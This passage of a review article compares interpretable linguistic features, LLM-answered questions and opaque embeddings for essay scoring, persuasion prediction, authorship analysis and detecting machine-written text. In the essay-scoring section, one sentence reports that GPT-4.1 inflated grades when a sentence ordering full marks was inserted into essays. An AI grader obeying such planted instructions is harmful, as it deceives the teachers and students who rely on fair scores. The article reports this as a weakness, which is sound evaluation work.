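| Tone | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Eltanbouly and colleagues conclude that the questions are the most important group, but this depends on how they divided the features. Removing the questions lowers kappa by 7.6 points, to about 0.519, while removing all six other groups together lowers it by 19 points, to 0.405. Removing any one of the other groups lowers kappa only slightly, partly because their features overlap. A model without the word count can still use the number of different words or the number of prepositions, both of which grow with length.

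By the same calculation, everything except the questions would close 67% of the gap between Starling's questions and ProTACT. This includes the four assignment features, which don't describe the wording.

The second dataset, ELLIPSE, shows the two blocks more clearly because the researchers tested each one alone. It contains 6,482 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, written for 44 assignments. Starling generated all the answers to the questions here.

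| Trait | Questions | Computed and assignment features | Hybrid | ProTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Syntax | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Grammar | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Conventions | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Phraseology | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The hybrid performs best on every trait. The gap closed is not a useful measure here because the questions alone already beat ProTACT, which ran without its feature for how well an essay stays on topic. Human graders of these essays agree with each other at a kappa below 0.6, so the hybrid's 0.53 may be close to the highest any scorer could reach.

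Grammar is the only trait on which the questions outperform the computed features. Balek and colleagues also found that a language model's grammar judgement predicted expert grades, while a rule-based checker did not. However, the TRATES features are a weak baseline for grammar because they count spelling mistakes but include no grammar checker.

Asking for a grade directly worked worse than asking the questions and fitting a model to the answers, partly because the direct grades were poorly calibrated. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open models grade essays without training on human scores. On ELLIPSE, even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded an average of 0.66 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5, and its kappa was 0.32. A constant offset like this lowers kappa, and training on human grades removes it. Some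 of the questions' advantage may therefore come from that training and have little to do with splitting up the rubric. Direct grading worked better for a single overall score. With the full rubric, the same model reached a kappa of 0.60 on a newer version of ASAP.

Answering the questions is also the slow part of TRATES. It took 2 to 7 seconds per essay and trait on one graphics card, compared with at most 0.14 seconds for all the computed features.

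### Why longer essays get higher scores

Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, selected ten features that earlier research had found to correlate with essay scores at 0.6 or above. All ten are counts that grow with essay length, such as the number of words, sentences, nouns and distinct words. A single count with a correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36% of the variation in scores.

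Longer essays tend to score higher partly because reasons, examples and replies to objections take up space. In a timed exam, fluent writers also produce more text, and students who run out of ideas stop early. Graders may also treat length as a sign of effort, in which case a model trained on their scores will reproduce that bias.

An essay score is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Length is at best a by-product of that quality, and students can write a long essay without it. If the commuter pasted the first complaint in twice, the word count would rise from 20 to 40 and the sentence count from 3 to 6, while the average sentence length, the reading grade and the number of different words (16) would stay the same. A scorer with a positive weight on word count would give the copy a higher score, and would give a lower score to a student who made the same case in fewer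 words.

High agreement with human graders does not rule out this problem. The students who wrote the ASAP and ELLIPSE essays had no reason to pad them for a program that counts words, so length was still a fairly reliable sign of quality. Once students know that a program is counting, the relationship between length and quality can weaken while the model's weight on length stays the same. Other statistics can also be manipulated, though length is the easiest. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, note that a student could raise a measure of vocabulary by stuffing an essay with synonyms and needless technical terms.

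Dropping word count from the model is not enough, because the coefficients of other counts will shift to make up for it. It is better to use rates, such as spelling mistakes per 100 words, and to set a length requirement separately. Questions also help, because they can be about the quality being graded. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) makes this point about argumentative essays, which graders should judge by the coherence of the reasoning. But a language model's answers may also favour long essays, a preference that Kucia and colleagues list among the known faults of language models as judges. Researchers could measure this by padding essays without adding content and checking whether the answers change, but none of these experiments did so.

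### Putting the counts in the prompt

Hou and colleagues listed the counts in the language model's prompt, after the essay, and had the model grade the essay. The prompt also stated that higher values usually go with higher scores. In the usual design, the counts and the model's answers go into a regression, which predicts the grade.

For Mistral 7B, adding all ten counts raised the average kappa on ASAP from 0.454 to 0.492. A BERT model trained on human grades scored 0.545, so the counts closed 42% of the gap. Kappa rose from 0.254 to 0.423 on the first assignment but fell from 0.526 to 0.493 on the third. On ELLIPSE, the three counts most closely related to scores helped slightly more than all ten, raising kappa from 0.454 to 0.481.

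The counts did not help GPT-4, whose average on ASAP went from 0.499 to 0.488. A stronger model may already roughly estimate length from the text, or it may give less weight to the counts. It is hard to tell which, because we can't inspect the effect of a count in the prompt the way we can inspect the weight on word count in a regression. Including the count in the prompt also makes the validity problem worse, because it in effect instructs the grader to reward long essays.

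### Dividing the rubric between model and counts

Karjus and colleagues used the two kinds of measurement separately. Their essays came from a 2024 trial run of Estonia's school-leaving exams, 781 from ninth-graders and 764 from twelfth-graders. Two people had graded each essay on nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. Commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the essays on every criterion using the official rubric, without training on human scores.

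For the five criteria that concern language and form, the researchers also trained regressions on 108 computed features: 53 grammatical features, 20 vocabulary measures, 12 surface features such as word and paragraph length, and 23 counts from programs that correct spelling and grammar. The regressions did about as well as the language models or better. Their advantage was clearest for punctuation, spelling and formatting, particularly in the twelfth grade.

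The punctuation regression used only three features, which record how often a correction program added, removed or replaced a punctuation mark. In the ninth grade, 64% of its predictions fell within the range of the two human scores. A student who loses a point can see why, because the program can show where commas are missing.

The comparison favours the regressions in two ways. They learned from the grades of other essays in the same exam, while the language models had only the rubric. They could also predict any decimal, while the language models had to give whole points. When one grader gives 1 and the other 2, the target is 1.5, so any whole number is off by at least half a point. Karjus and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but think the difference on these three criteria is too large to be explained by it.

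The researchers did not combine the computed features and the language models' grades into one prediction, so the experiment cannot show how much a hybrid would gain. They propose choosing the best tool for each criterion and leaving the final decision to people. Language models could then judge content and argument, which the computed features did not cover.

Separating the criteria also limits the damage from some kinds of cheating. GPT-4.1 raised its scores for 100 essays by an average of 6.4 points out of 27 when the researchers added a sentence ordering the grader to give full marks. Such a sentence would have almost no effect on a count of missing commas.

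### Do opaque models already contain these statistics?

A trained transformer, the type of network behind BERT and modern language models, takes the whole text as input and might learn to estimate length and sentence structure. If it does, part of what a hybrid gains over questions alone is information the opaque model already has, and adding the statistics to that model should help very little.

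Wong and Tanner (2026), in *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment*, examined the internals of such models. They used 9,685 sentences in five languages, each labelled with one of six language proficiency levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). They compared classifiers that used computed features, excluding readability formulas, with transformers trained on the sentences. The scores are quadratic weighted kappa for the best model of each type.

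| | English | Arabic | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed features | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The classifiers' most important features were mainly measures of length. The total number of characters was among the top three in every language, and long words also indicated a harder level.

To find out whether the transformers had learned the same features, Wong and Tanner took the 100 sentences with the highest value of a feature, such as the number of characters, and 100 random sentences. They trained a linear classifier on the transformer's internal activations to distinguish the two groups. The classifier's weights define a direction that, in that case, roughly means "more characters". They then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the predicted probability of each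 level.

In the first six layers of the English BERT model, shifting the representations towards longer sentences, longer words and more nouns made the model more likely to predict C2 and less likely to predict A1, as in the feature-based classifiers. A similar pattern appeared in at least one model for French, Hindi and Russian. In Arabic, linear classifiers separated the groups with 90% to 98% accuracy for the top features, but shifts in these directions had no consistent effect on the predictions, so the model contained the information but did not appear to use it in any simple way.

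This is good evidence that transformers pick up rough versions of surface statistics, but it does not show that they contain exact ones. Telling the 100 longest sentences from a random set is easy, and doing it doesn't show whether the activations distinguish 21 words from 24. Long sentences also tend to have more clauses and rarer words, so a direction that separates them may partly represent those properties. The agreement held only in certain ranges of layers, which the researchers identified by looking for a consistent pattern, and the multilingual model they tested was erratic in English.

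Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) tested the combination directly in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. German speakers rated machine-written summaries and translations from 0 to 6, overall and on four qualities such as complexity. For each kind of rating, the researchers selected 20 of 121 linguistic features and joined them to a transformer's 1,024-number embedding.

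In one version of the combination, the transformer was trained with the 20 features attached. In the other, the transformer was trained first, and then a separate support vector regression, which can model curved relationships, was fitted to the transformer's embedding and the features. The table gives the typical error in rating points (root mean squared error), so lower is better.

| Target | 20 features alone | Transformer alone | With features, trained together | With features, separate regression |
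|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, four qualities | 0.892 | 0.844 | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| Translations, four qualities | 1.026 | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.958 |
| Summaries, overall | not reported | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.891 |
| Translations, overall | not reported | 1.007 | 1.173 | 1.087 |

A plain linear regression on twenty features came within about 6% of the transformer's error. At least one combination beat the transformer in three of the four rows, by 2% to 6%. Pham and colleagues conclude that the features supply information the transformer lacks.

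The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The cleanest comparison is between the transformer alone and the transformer trained together with the features, because only the features differ. In that comparison, adding the features improved results in one row and worsened them in three. The separate regression did better on summaries, but it also used a different learning method and trained on 20% more texts, since it didn't need to hold any out to decide when to stop training. Fitting the same regression to the embedding without the features would show which of these changes mattered.

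The datasets are also tiny, with 91 summaries and 106 translations for the four qualities and 77 of each for the overall ratings. A transformer with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily fail to learn even average sentence length from so few examples, even if it could from thousands. Computed features would then help opaque models most where labelled texts are scarce, which would also fit Hou and colleagues' result that counts helped the small untrained grader but not GPT-4.

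## Predicting which argument changes a reader's mind

Length also helps to predict which arguments persuade people online. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) used these awards to set up a prediction task. The task is to pick which of two replies to the same post won a delta, so guessing is right half the time. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) used the same pairs to compare LLM-scored features, surface statistics and an opaque embedding.

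In one pair, the poster argues that drivers should be free to choose their own speed. One reply is a numbered list of questions about who would define reckless driving and how courts would assign blame. The delta went to the other, longer reply, which describes the danger of mixing cars going 35 and 65 miles an hour.

Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of argument with the losing one from the same discussion whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity as the number of words the two replies share divided by the number of different words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "the". This matching keeps the subject roughly constant, so the replies differ mainly in how they make their case. It produced 3,456 pairs for training and 807 from later months for testing. The labels are noisy for a program that uses only the opening replies, because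 a challenger may have won the delta with a later reply.

### Separating wording from length

Word count alone correctly predicted the outcome for about 60% of the test pairs when Tan and colleagues used only the opening replies, and for 66% when they included the challengers' later messages. They did not have enough data to match the pairs on both topic and length. In a pilot study, annotators found replies with similar vocabulary easier to compare than replies of similar length, so the researchers matched on vocabulary. To control for length, they then cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the word count of the shorter one and repeated the analysis. Because the replies in each pair were now equally long, word count scored 50%, the same as chance.

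The most useful features compared the words of a reply with those of the original post. Winning replies shared more content words with the post than losing replies did, but these made up a smaller fraction of their vocabulary. For example, a reply with 200 different words, 44 of them in the post, shares more words than a reply with 100, 30 of them in the post, but a smaller fraction (22% instead of 30%). After truncation, winning replies shared fewer words with the post by both measures, which suggests that introducing new vocabulary is associated with persuasion regardless of length.

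These overlap measures scored 65.1% on the test pairs, compared with 59.6% for the baseline. After truncation they still scored about 64%, but style features, such as counts of pronouns, hedges and question marks, became considerably less accurate. Winners had higher raw counts of most style features at least partly because they wrote more, but they used more links even after truncation. Readability made no significant difference in opening replies.

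Truncation even reversed the relationship between some features and persuasion. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and it falls as a text grows because words recur. Pasting the commuter's complaint in twice would lower its ratio from 0.8 to 0.4. Winning replies had lower ratios than losing ones at full length, but higher ratios when both were cut to the same number of words. A model trained on the full replies could therefore associate repetition with persuasion when the repetition only reflected length.

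Truncation is a strict control for length, though, because it removes the end of the longer argument, where the conclusion may be, and makes features based on complete sentences impossible to compute. A feature that still predicts after truncation must carry information beyond length, but Tan and colleagues warn that a feature that stops predicting may still matter.

Later datasets control for length in other ways. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) limited the length of arguments during collection, which makes the quality labels less dependent on length but may leave a model unable to judge long arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists length among the factors that affect how good an argument seems.

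Removing only the pairs with the most unequal lengths is a much weaker control. *PerSo* (2026), which tests language models on 200 pairs of Reddit replies, reports only a modest loss of accuracy after dropping 33 pairs in which the winner was more than 4.97 times as long as the loser. Those 33 were the top quarter of the pairs with a longer winner, so the winner must have been longer in about 132 of the 200 pairs. Always choosing the longer reply would therefore have been right about 66% of the time before the removal and 59% after it, so length was still a useful clue.

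### Finding features by comparing debates

Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare 300 exchanges from the training data two at a time, rather than starting from a list of features. Each exchange consisted of a post and one reply, and each appeared in 40 comparisons, for a total of 6,000. The two exchanges in a comparison always came from different discussions. The model identified how they differed in ways that might affect persuasion, and which one showed more of each quality. It named between seven and eight differences per comparison, in 17,724 different phrasings overall.

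A larger model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, grouped the phrases that appeared at least ten times into 45 features. Some described the original post, which is the same for both replies in a test pair, so they could not help to choose between the replies. After removing these features, a catch-all group and one stray label, 29 features remained, including concrete illustration, use of counterexamples and confrontational tone.

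The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the comparisons to find which features GPT-5.4 mini had judged consistently. The model gives each exchange an unknown score on each feature. If d is the score of the exchange shown first minus the score of the other, the chance that the judge mentions the feature is σ(log(2 cosh d) + γ), and the chance that it then names the first exchange as having more of it is σ(d + β). The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A mention becomes more likely as the scores move further apart, γ adjusts for how often the judge mentions a feature regardless of the scores, and β adjusts for any bias toward one position in the prompt. The researchers chose the values that made the judge's answers most probable, with a small penalty on large scores. Sixteen of the 29 features passed two checks, which required that the comparisons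 determine their scores well enough and that at least 75% of the spread in those scores reflect real differences between exchanges.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini rate each exchange from 0 to 10 on every feature, with 5 meaning a typical amount. They did this twice, with the features in a different order each time, and averaged the ratings. They then fitted a penalised logistic regression to the differences between the two replies' ratings to predict which reply was more likely to have won. They also tried a more expensive method in which GPT-5.4 mini compared exchanges feature by feature. It took 32,000 calls and was slightly less accurate, at 61.38%.

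### Accuracy with 400 and 3,411 training pairs

Arnaudo and colleagues used only opening replies of 20 to 1,200 words, which left 3,411 training pairs and 800 test pairs. They trained most of the models on 400 pairs. The 95% interval for each trained model's score extends a little over 3 points in either direction.

| Representation | Entries | Training pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' hand-built features | 3,205 | 400 | 63.75 |
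| Discovered features | 29 | 400 | 62.63 |
| Discovered features, reliable ones only | 16 | 400 | 62.13 |
| Opaque embedding | 3,072 | 400 | 61.63 |
| Features GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing data | 16 | 400 | 61.25 |
| Features GPT-5.4 proposed from a large sample | 42 | 400 | 59.88 |
| Reply length | 1 | 400 | 59.25 |
| Language model picks the winner directly | none | none | 56.94 |
| Opaque embedding | 3,072 | 3,411 | 64.88 |
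| Bag of words | 11,348 | 3,411 | 61.25 |
| Part-of-speech counts | 42 | 3,411 | 60.50 |

Many of the 3,205 hand-built features are surface statistics, including the overlap measures, the style counts and a bag of words. The bag of words probably accounts for most of the features.

A regression on length alone can only learn to pick the longer reply, which was right for 474 of the 800 pairs. The embedding trained on 400 pairs was right for 493, the 29 discovered features for 501 and the hand-built features for 510. Length alone therefore achieves about 80% of the embedding's improvement over chance (9.25 of 11.63 percentage points). The four scores are close enough that another sample of 800 pairs could change their order.

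With 400 training pairs, the discovered features are already a point ahead of the embedding, so a hybrid has no gap to close and the formula for the gap closed has a negative denominator. The embedding trails partly because 400 pairs are too few to learn 3,072 coefficients well. With all 3,411 pairs, its accuracy rises by 3.25 points and it leads the discovered features by 2.25 points.

That lead reflects differences in both the features and the amount of training data, because the discovered features have not been scored with the full training data. More data would probably help a regression with 29 coefficients less than one with 3,072, so a small gap of unknown size is likely to remain. Rating the other 3,011 training pairs would take about 6,000 calls to GPT-5.4 mini per round, far fewer than the 32,000 that the pairwise method used. Even a gap of 2.25 points would amount to only 18 test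 pairs, so each additional pair that a hybrid got right would close almost 6% of it.

In 2016, Tan and colleagues' overlap measures scored 65.1% with 3,456 training pairs. Simple word counting thus did about as well as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which scored 64.88% on nearly the same test pairs. The bag of words, which ignores the original post, scored about four points lower than the overlap measures.

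Asking a language model to judge persuasiveness as a whole works less well than counting words. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had five models rate replies in Tan and colleagues' dataset on a scale of 1 to 10. The higher-rated reply was the winner in only 54% to 57% of pairs. Predictions improved when the models analysed and rated six persuasion strategies, such as distraction and attacks on reputation. This experiment and the one by Arnaudo and colleagues suggest that the models pick up information that their overall judgments don't reflect.

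The forum posts date from 2013 to 2015, so GPT-5.4 mini's training data may include them, along with which replies won. Arnaudo and colleagues checked for this by asking the model about the same exchanges with and without the forum's name. Its accuracy was 53.6% both times, so naming the forum did not help it recall outcomes.

### Do the discovered features measure length?

Arnaudo and colleagues do not report how strongly the 29 features correlate with reply length. Their prompts told the language model to ignore "length in itself", but a model may not fully follow that instruction. Limiting replies to 1,200 words had little effect, since it removed only 45 training pairs and 7 test pairs. In a separate experiment on artificial cover letters, they designed the target properties so that none had a correlation with length above about 0.22, but nothing keeps the correlation that low in real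 debates.

Most of the features that favour winners take more words to write. The winner had the higher rating for concrete illustration in 60.4% of test pairs, for a structured, multi-step rebuttal in 58.3% and for supporting evidence in 57.5%. Of the 29 features, 19 significantly favoured winners and none significantly favoured losers. Length could produce this pattern, but so could a general difference in quality, or a halo effect in which the language model's favourable overall judgement of a reply raises its rating on every feature.

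Chen, Chen and Li (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that length influences such ratings. They asked eight language models whether individual replies from the same forum would change the poster's view. Reply length was the strongest positive predictor of both the deltas people had awarded (odds ratio 1.46) and the models' judgements (odds ratio 1.36). Length may affect ratings of a specific quality, such as confrontational tone, much less than it affects these overall judgements.

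A feature can correlate with length without being misleading. Three examples take more words than one, so a correct rating of concrete illustration should tend to rise with length. Length would be leaking into the rating if the language model rated a long reply higher even though its examples were no better or more numerous. The padding test suggested for essay scoring would separate these two explanations. A simpler first step would be to correlate the difference in each rating with the difference in word count, using the existing ratings.

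### The untested hybrid

Arnaudo and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendix, a model that combines the discovered features with reply length or with the hand-built features. Adding length would show whether word count improves prediction beyond the 29 ratings. It would also change what the coefficients mean, since the weight on concrete illustration would then reflect comparisons between replies of equal length.

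The existing scores allow a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose that each representation gives the winner a higher score by some average margin, with normally distributed variation around it. An accuracy of 59.25% then corresponds to a margin of 0.234 standard deviations for length, and 62.63% to a margin of 0.322 for the discovered features. If the two signals were independent, the best combination would have a margin of

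√(0.234² + 0.322²) = 0.398

which corresponds to an accuracy of 65.5%. If the ratings already contained all the useful information about length, the hybrid would stay at 62.6%. The likely range is therefore about 3 points wide, and its upper end is slightly above the embedding's score with the full training data.

Even the largest gain in this range would be hard to confirm with 800 test pairs. If the hybrid and the discovered features gave different answers for 120 of them, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A gain of 3 points would be roughly two standard errors, and a gain of 1 point could easily be due to chance. A fair test would also add length as a feature to the embedding.

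Word overlap with the original post may be a more useful addition than length. None of the 29 features directly measures how much new vocabulary a reply adds, although this was the best predictor in the 2016 experiments and kept most of its accuracy after truncation. Language models may also misjudge its effect. Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to award a delta to replies whose words differed from the post's (odds ratio 1.15), while the models were less likely to rate such replies as persuasive (0.91). A program can compute the overlap exactly, so the regression could learn its effect from the deltas without relying on the models' ratings.

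## Recognising authors and machine-written text

Writers have habits that hardly depend on their subject, such as how often they use "upon", where they put commas and which phrases they repeat. In 1963, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of function words (grammatical words like "the", "by" and "upon") to work out who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers. A question embedding should lose much of this evidence, because a fixed list of questions cannot cover every word or phrase an author might overuse, and language models often miscount.

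LISA, a representation of style built from named attributes, is much worse than opaque embeddings at recognising authors. Generic counts alone do little better than LISA, so adding them to it may not make up most of the difference.

### From GPT-3's descriptions to 768 attributes

*Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs* (Patel, Rao and colleagues, 2023) built LISA from 10,000 Reddit posts, ten from each of 1,000 authors. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, described the style of each post using 93 prompts. Six were open-ended questions on topics such as the writer's grammar or punctuation. The other 87 each covered one feature, such as sarcasm, swear words or the Oxford comma. GPT-3 was then prompted to split each description into short sentences, such as "The author is using a casual tone." The process cost about $8,000 and produced 1.26 million attributes, many of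 which differ only in wording.

The researchers used GPT-3's output to train a smaller network, SFAM, to estimate the probability that an attribute fits a text. Half of the training examples paired a text with an attribute that GPT-3 had assigned to it. The other half paired a text with an attribute very different from one GPT-3 had assigned to it, and the researchers assumed that these attributes did not apply. SFAM reached an F1 score of 0.92 on attributes held out from training, but this score measures agreement with GPT-3, not with people.

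SFAM's scores agreed much less with human labels, with an average correlation of 0.34 over 55 comparisons with existing labelled data. The correlation was high for negative tone in restaurant and shop reviews (0.79), but almost zero for simple language and incorrect grammar (0.02 to 0.08).

LISA has 768 attributes because BERT's vectors have 768 entries. The first 87 correspond to the single-feature prompts. The researchers filtered the other 681 from GPT-3's sentences, keeping attributes that applied to between 10 and 600 authors and dropping near-duplicates. They also rejected sentences with negations, quotation marks or the word "mentions", which usually pointed to content. They then trained another network to produce all 768 of SFAM's scores in one pass. Because SFAM itself imitates GPT-3, LISA's entries are only indirectly LLM-scored features.

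The distance between two raw LISA vectors weights every attribute equally. To fix this, Patel and colleagues learned a weight for each attribute from pairs of texts by the same author. They also tried a matrix that mixes the 768 scores into 64 numbers, but those numbers no longer correspond to individual named attributes.

### LISA, counts and opaque embeddings on the same tests

Patel and colleagues evaluated LISA on STEL, a test in which each question has two pairs of sentences. The sentences in both pairs differ in the same respect, such as formality. In that case, a representation is right if its similarities match the formal sentence in one pair with the formal sentence in the other, and the informal with the informal. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The table compares LISA with LIWC, a program that counts words in fixed categories, and with CISR, an opaque embedding trained to recognize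 authors across different topics.

| Representation | Formality | Complexity | Digits for letters | Contractions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC word counts | 52 | 52 | 50 | 99 | 63 |
| LISA, raw | 69 | 57 | 80 | 77 | 71 |
| LISA, best learned weights | 73 | 65 | 85 | 92 | 79 |
| CISR | 84 | 59 | 56 | 96 | 74 |

LIWC's word counts are nearly perfect on contractions but close to useless on the other three properties. Using LIWC for contractions and raw LISA for the others would raise LISA's average from 71 to 76, above CISR. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on choosing the better tool after seeing the results, but it illustrates what a hybrid could gain.

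Patel and colleagues gave worked examples of authorship verification (deciding whether two texts have the same author) but no scores, which later papers provide. *StyleDistance* (2024) introduced an opaque embedding whose average AUC on verification tasks from 2011 to 2015 was 0.64, higher than LISA's. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) ran a much larger comparison that also included surface statistics. The table gives scores multiplied by 100 for three types of task: judging whether two texts belong together, mostly by author (AUC), finding other texts by the same author (mean reciprocal rank), and recovering computed linguistic features from the representation (accuracy, where guessing scores 20).

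| Representation | Judging pairs | Finding an author's texts | Recovering linguistic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 62.40 | 42.96 | 46.38 |
| Function-word counts | 60.88 | 43.14 | 37.98 |
| TF-IDF over n-grams | 64.45 | 50.95 | 55.74 |
| Surface and part-of-speech features | 60.48 | 39.52 | 53.30 |
| StyleDistance | 66.21 | 49.61 | 57.87 |
| STAR | 73.28 | 66.96 | 49.86 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 73.12 | 77.64 | 53.75 |

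LISA recognizes authors about as well as function-word counts do, and slightly less well than TF-IDF. STAR and LUAR, two opaque embeddings trained to place texts by the same author close together, score far higher than all three. A classifier recovers linguistic features less accurately from LISA than from most of the other representations (last column), as expected if named attributes lose information about the wording.

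The comparison puts the counts at a disadvantage because it measures their similarity without first learning which counts distinguish authors. Rivera Soto and colleagues expect features chosen for each dataset to do better.

### Where style runs into content

LISA verifies authorship much better when the topic helps identify the author. On the benchmark's easy pairs, where it often does, LISA has an AUC of 84.41, compared with 79.39 for CISR. On hard pairs, where topic doesn't help, LISA's AUC falls to 47.86, slightly worse than guessing, while CISR's is 65.56. These results suggest that much of LISA's success comes from content, although its attributes were meant to describe style.

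Patel and colleagues had already found signs of this. They checked 2,000 attribute scores by hand, taking the 20 highest-scoring attributes for each of 100 texts, and found four kinds of problem:

- In 3% of cases, the attribute described content, as in "The author is using words related to the game they are discussing."
- In 2%, LISA confused content with style. A text containing the word "caution" could score high on "The author is cautious."
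- In 6%, it had learned a misleading association. Excited texts scored high on "The author uses two exclamation marks" even when they had none.
- In 10%, the attribute was plainly wrong, and sometimes the opposite was true.

If these problems did not overlap, about 79% of the scores were reasonable or at least plausible. The check covered only high scores, so it does not measure how often LISA misses an attribute that is present.

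The 3% probably understates the role of content. About 20 of the 87 single-feature prompts concern words related to subjects such as food, money, religion, politics or pets. Such words may reflect a writer's preoccupations, but they also reveal what a post is about. In one worked example, the attribute that best separated a post about electrical plugs from another author's post was the one for words related to a game.

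Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that LISA captures word frequencies and unusual words or phrases poorly, because no fixed list of 768 attributes could cover them. They accept this loss to keep the representation readable.

### Detecting machine-written text from counts alone

Surface statistics do much better at separating human from machine-written text. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) computed 284 features for human texts from 10 domains, including news, stories and reviews, and for continuations of those texts by 30 language models. The features range from sentence length and parts of speech to dictionary ratings of words' emotional tone. A linear classifier used them to predict whether a human or a machine wrote each text. The paper compared this classifier with Longformer, an opaque network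 trained on the same texts.

| Test texts | Computed features: F1 | Longformer: F1 | Computed features: AUC | Longformer: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same models and domains as in training | 83.2 | 90.7 | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| Four new domains, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 0.883 | 0.892 |

Longformer outperforms the classifier with computed features on familiar domains, but its F1 score falls by 20 points on new ones, while the classifier's falls by only 2. Longformer still ranks the new texts slightly better by AUC, so its low F1 score comes largely from a cut-off that no longer suits the data. A few labelled examples from the new domains might be enough to correct the cut-off.

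The computed features also work less well on some unfamiliar models. When El Attar and colleagues left one family of models out of training and tested on it, the average F1 score was 62.4, compared with 74.1 for classifiers trained and tested on the same family. Leaving out a domain lowered the average from 90.3 to 80.0. Leaving out both the family and the domain gave an average of 60.2.

The strongest features are three measures of lexical richness, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. Removing them lowered the F1 score from 83.2 to 68.9 on familiar material and from 81.1 to 57.5 on the new domains. A classifier using only these three features scored 89.4 on the new domains, so adding the other 281 lowered the score by about 8 points, because the classifier learned patterns from them that did not hold there. A hybrid with hundreds of surface statistics could have the same problem, even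 if it does well on test texts similar to its training texts.

Some measures of lexical richness, such as the type-token ratio, depend on length, so a difference in length between human and machine texts could look like a difference in vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) reports that vocabulary measures remained among the most important features after controlling for length, which makes length less likely to be the whole explanation.

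Shan and colleagues used only 14 features, and a logistic regression with these features correctly classified 91.7% of texts from eight models and five domains. To find the most stable features, they measured how much accuracy each one contributed in 14 settings, such as a single domain or a single model, and divided its average contribution by the standard deviation. Lexical diversity and entropy came out on top. In its standard form, entropy is

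H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text's words taken up by word i. It is high when a text spreads its use evenly over many words. The commuter's first complaint has four words that occur twice and twelve that occur once, so its entropy is 3.92 bits. If no word were repeated, it would be 4.32. Unlike the type-token ratio, entropy doesn't change if the complaint is pasted in twice.

On average, lexical diversity was about two standard deviations higher in machine-written texts than in human ones, and entropy was about one standard deviation higher. The two studies agree on lexical diversity but less clearly on entropy. El Attar and colleagues found that removing their information-theoretic features lowered the results by 1.5 points on familiar material and slightly improved them on new domains. Entropy overlaps with vocabulary measures, so removing it may have little effect on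 a classifier that keeps those measures.

How well the 14 features work depends on the model that wrote the text. Accuracy was 99.1% for Qwen 7B, a small open model, but 79.5% for the much larger GPT-OSS 120B. For two commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, it was 82.1% and 78.6%. Text from stronger models may be harder to distinguish from human writing using these counts, though eight open models and two commercial ones are too few to establish a trend.

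### When a model edits a human text

Shan and colleagues also had three models edit 1,000 human texts, with edits ranging from correcting grammar to changing the tone. Editing barely raised lexical diversity and slightly lowered entropy, so the edited texts did not become more like machine-written ones on these measures. The largest effect was a fall in lexical density, the proportion of content words.

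The table gives the AUC for telling each pair of categories apart. EditLens is a neural detector that estimates how much a model has edited a text. The last row averages its score with the regression's.

| Method | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens, larger version | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average of the two | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

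The 14 features separate edited from generated text almost perfectly but do not reliably separate edited from human text. The fall in lexical density was more than three times its standard deviation across pairs, but that figure comes from comparing each edited text with its own original. A detector has only one version of each text, and the normal differences between writers can easily hide a consistent shift.

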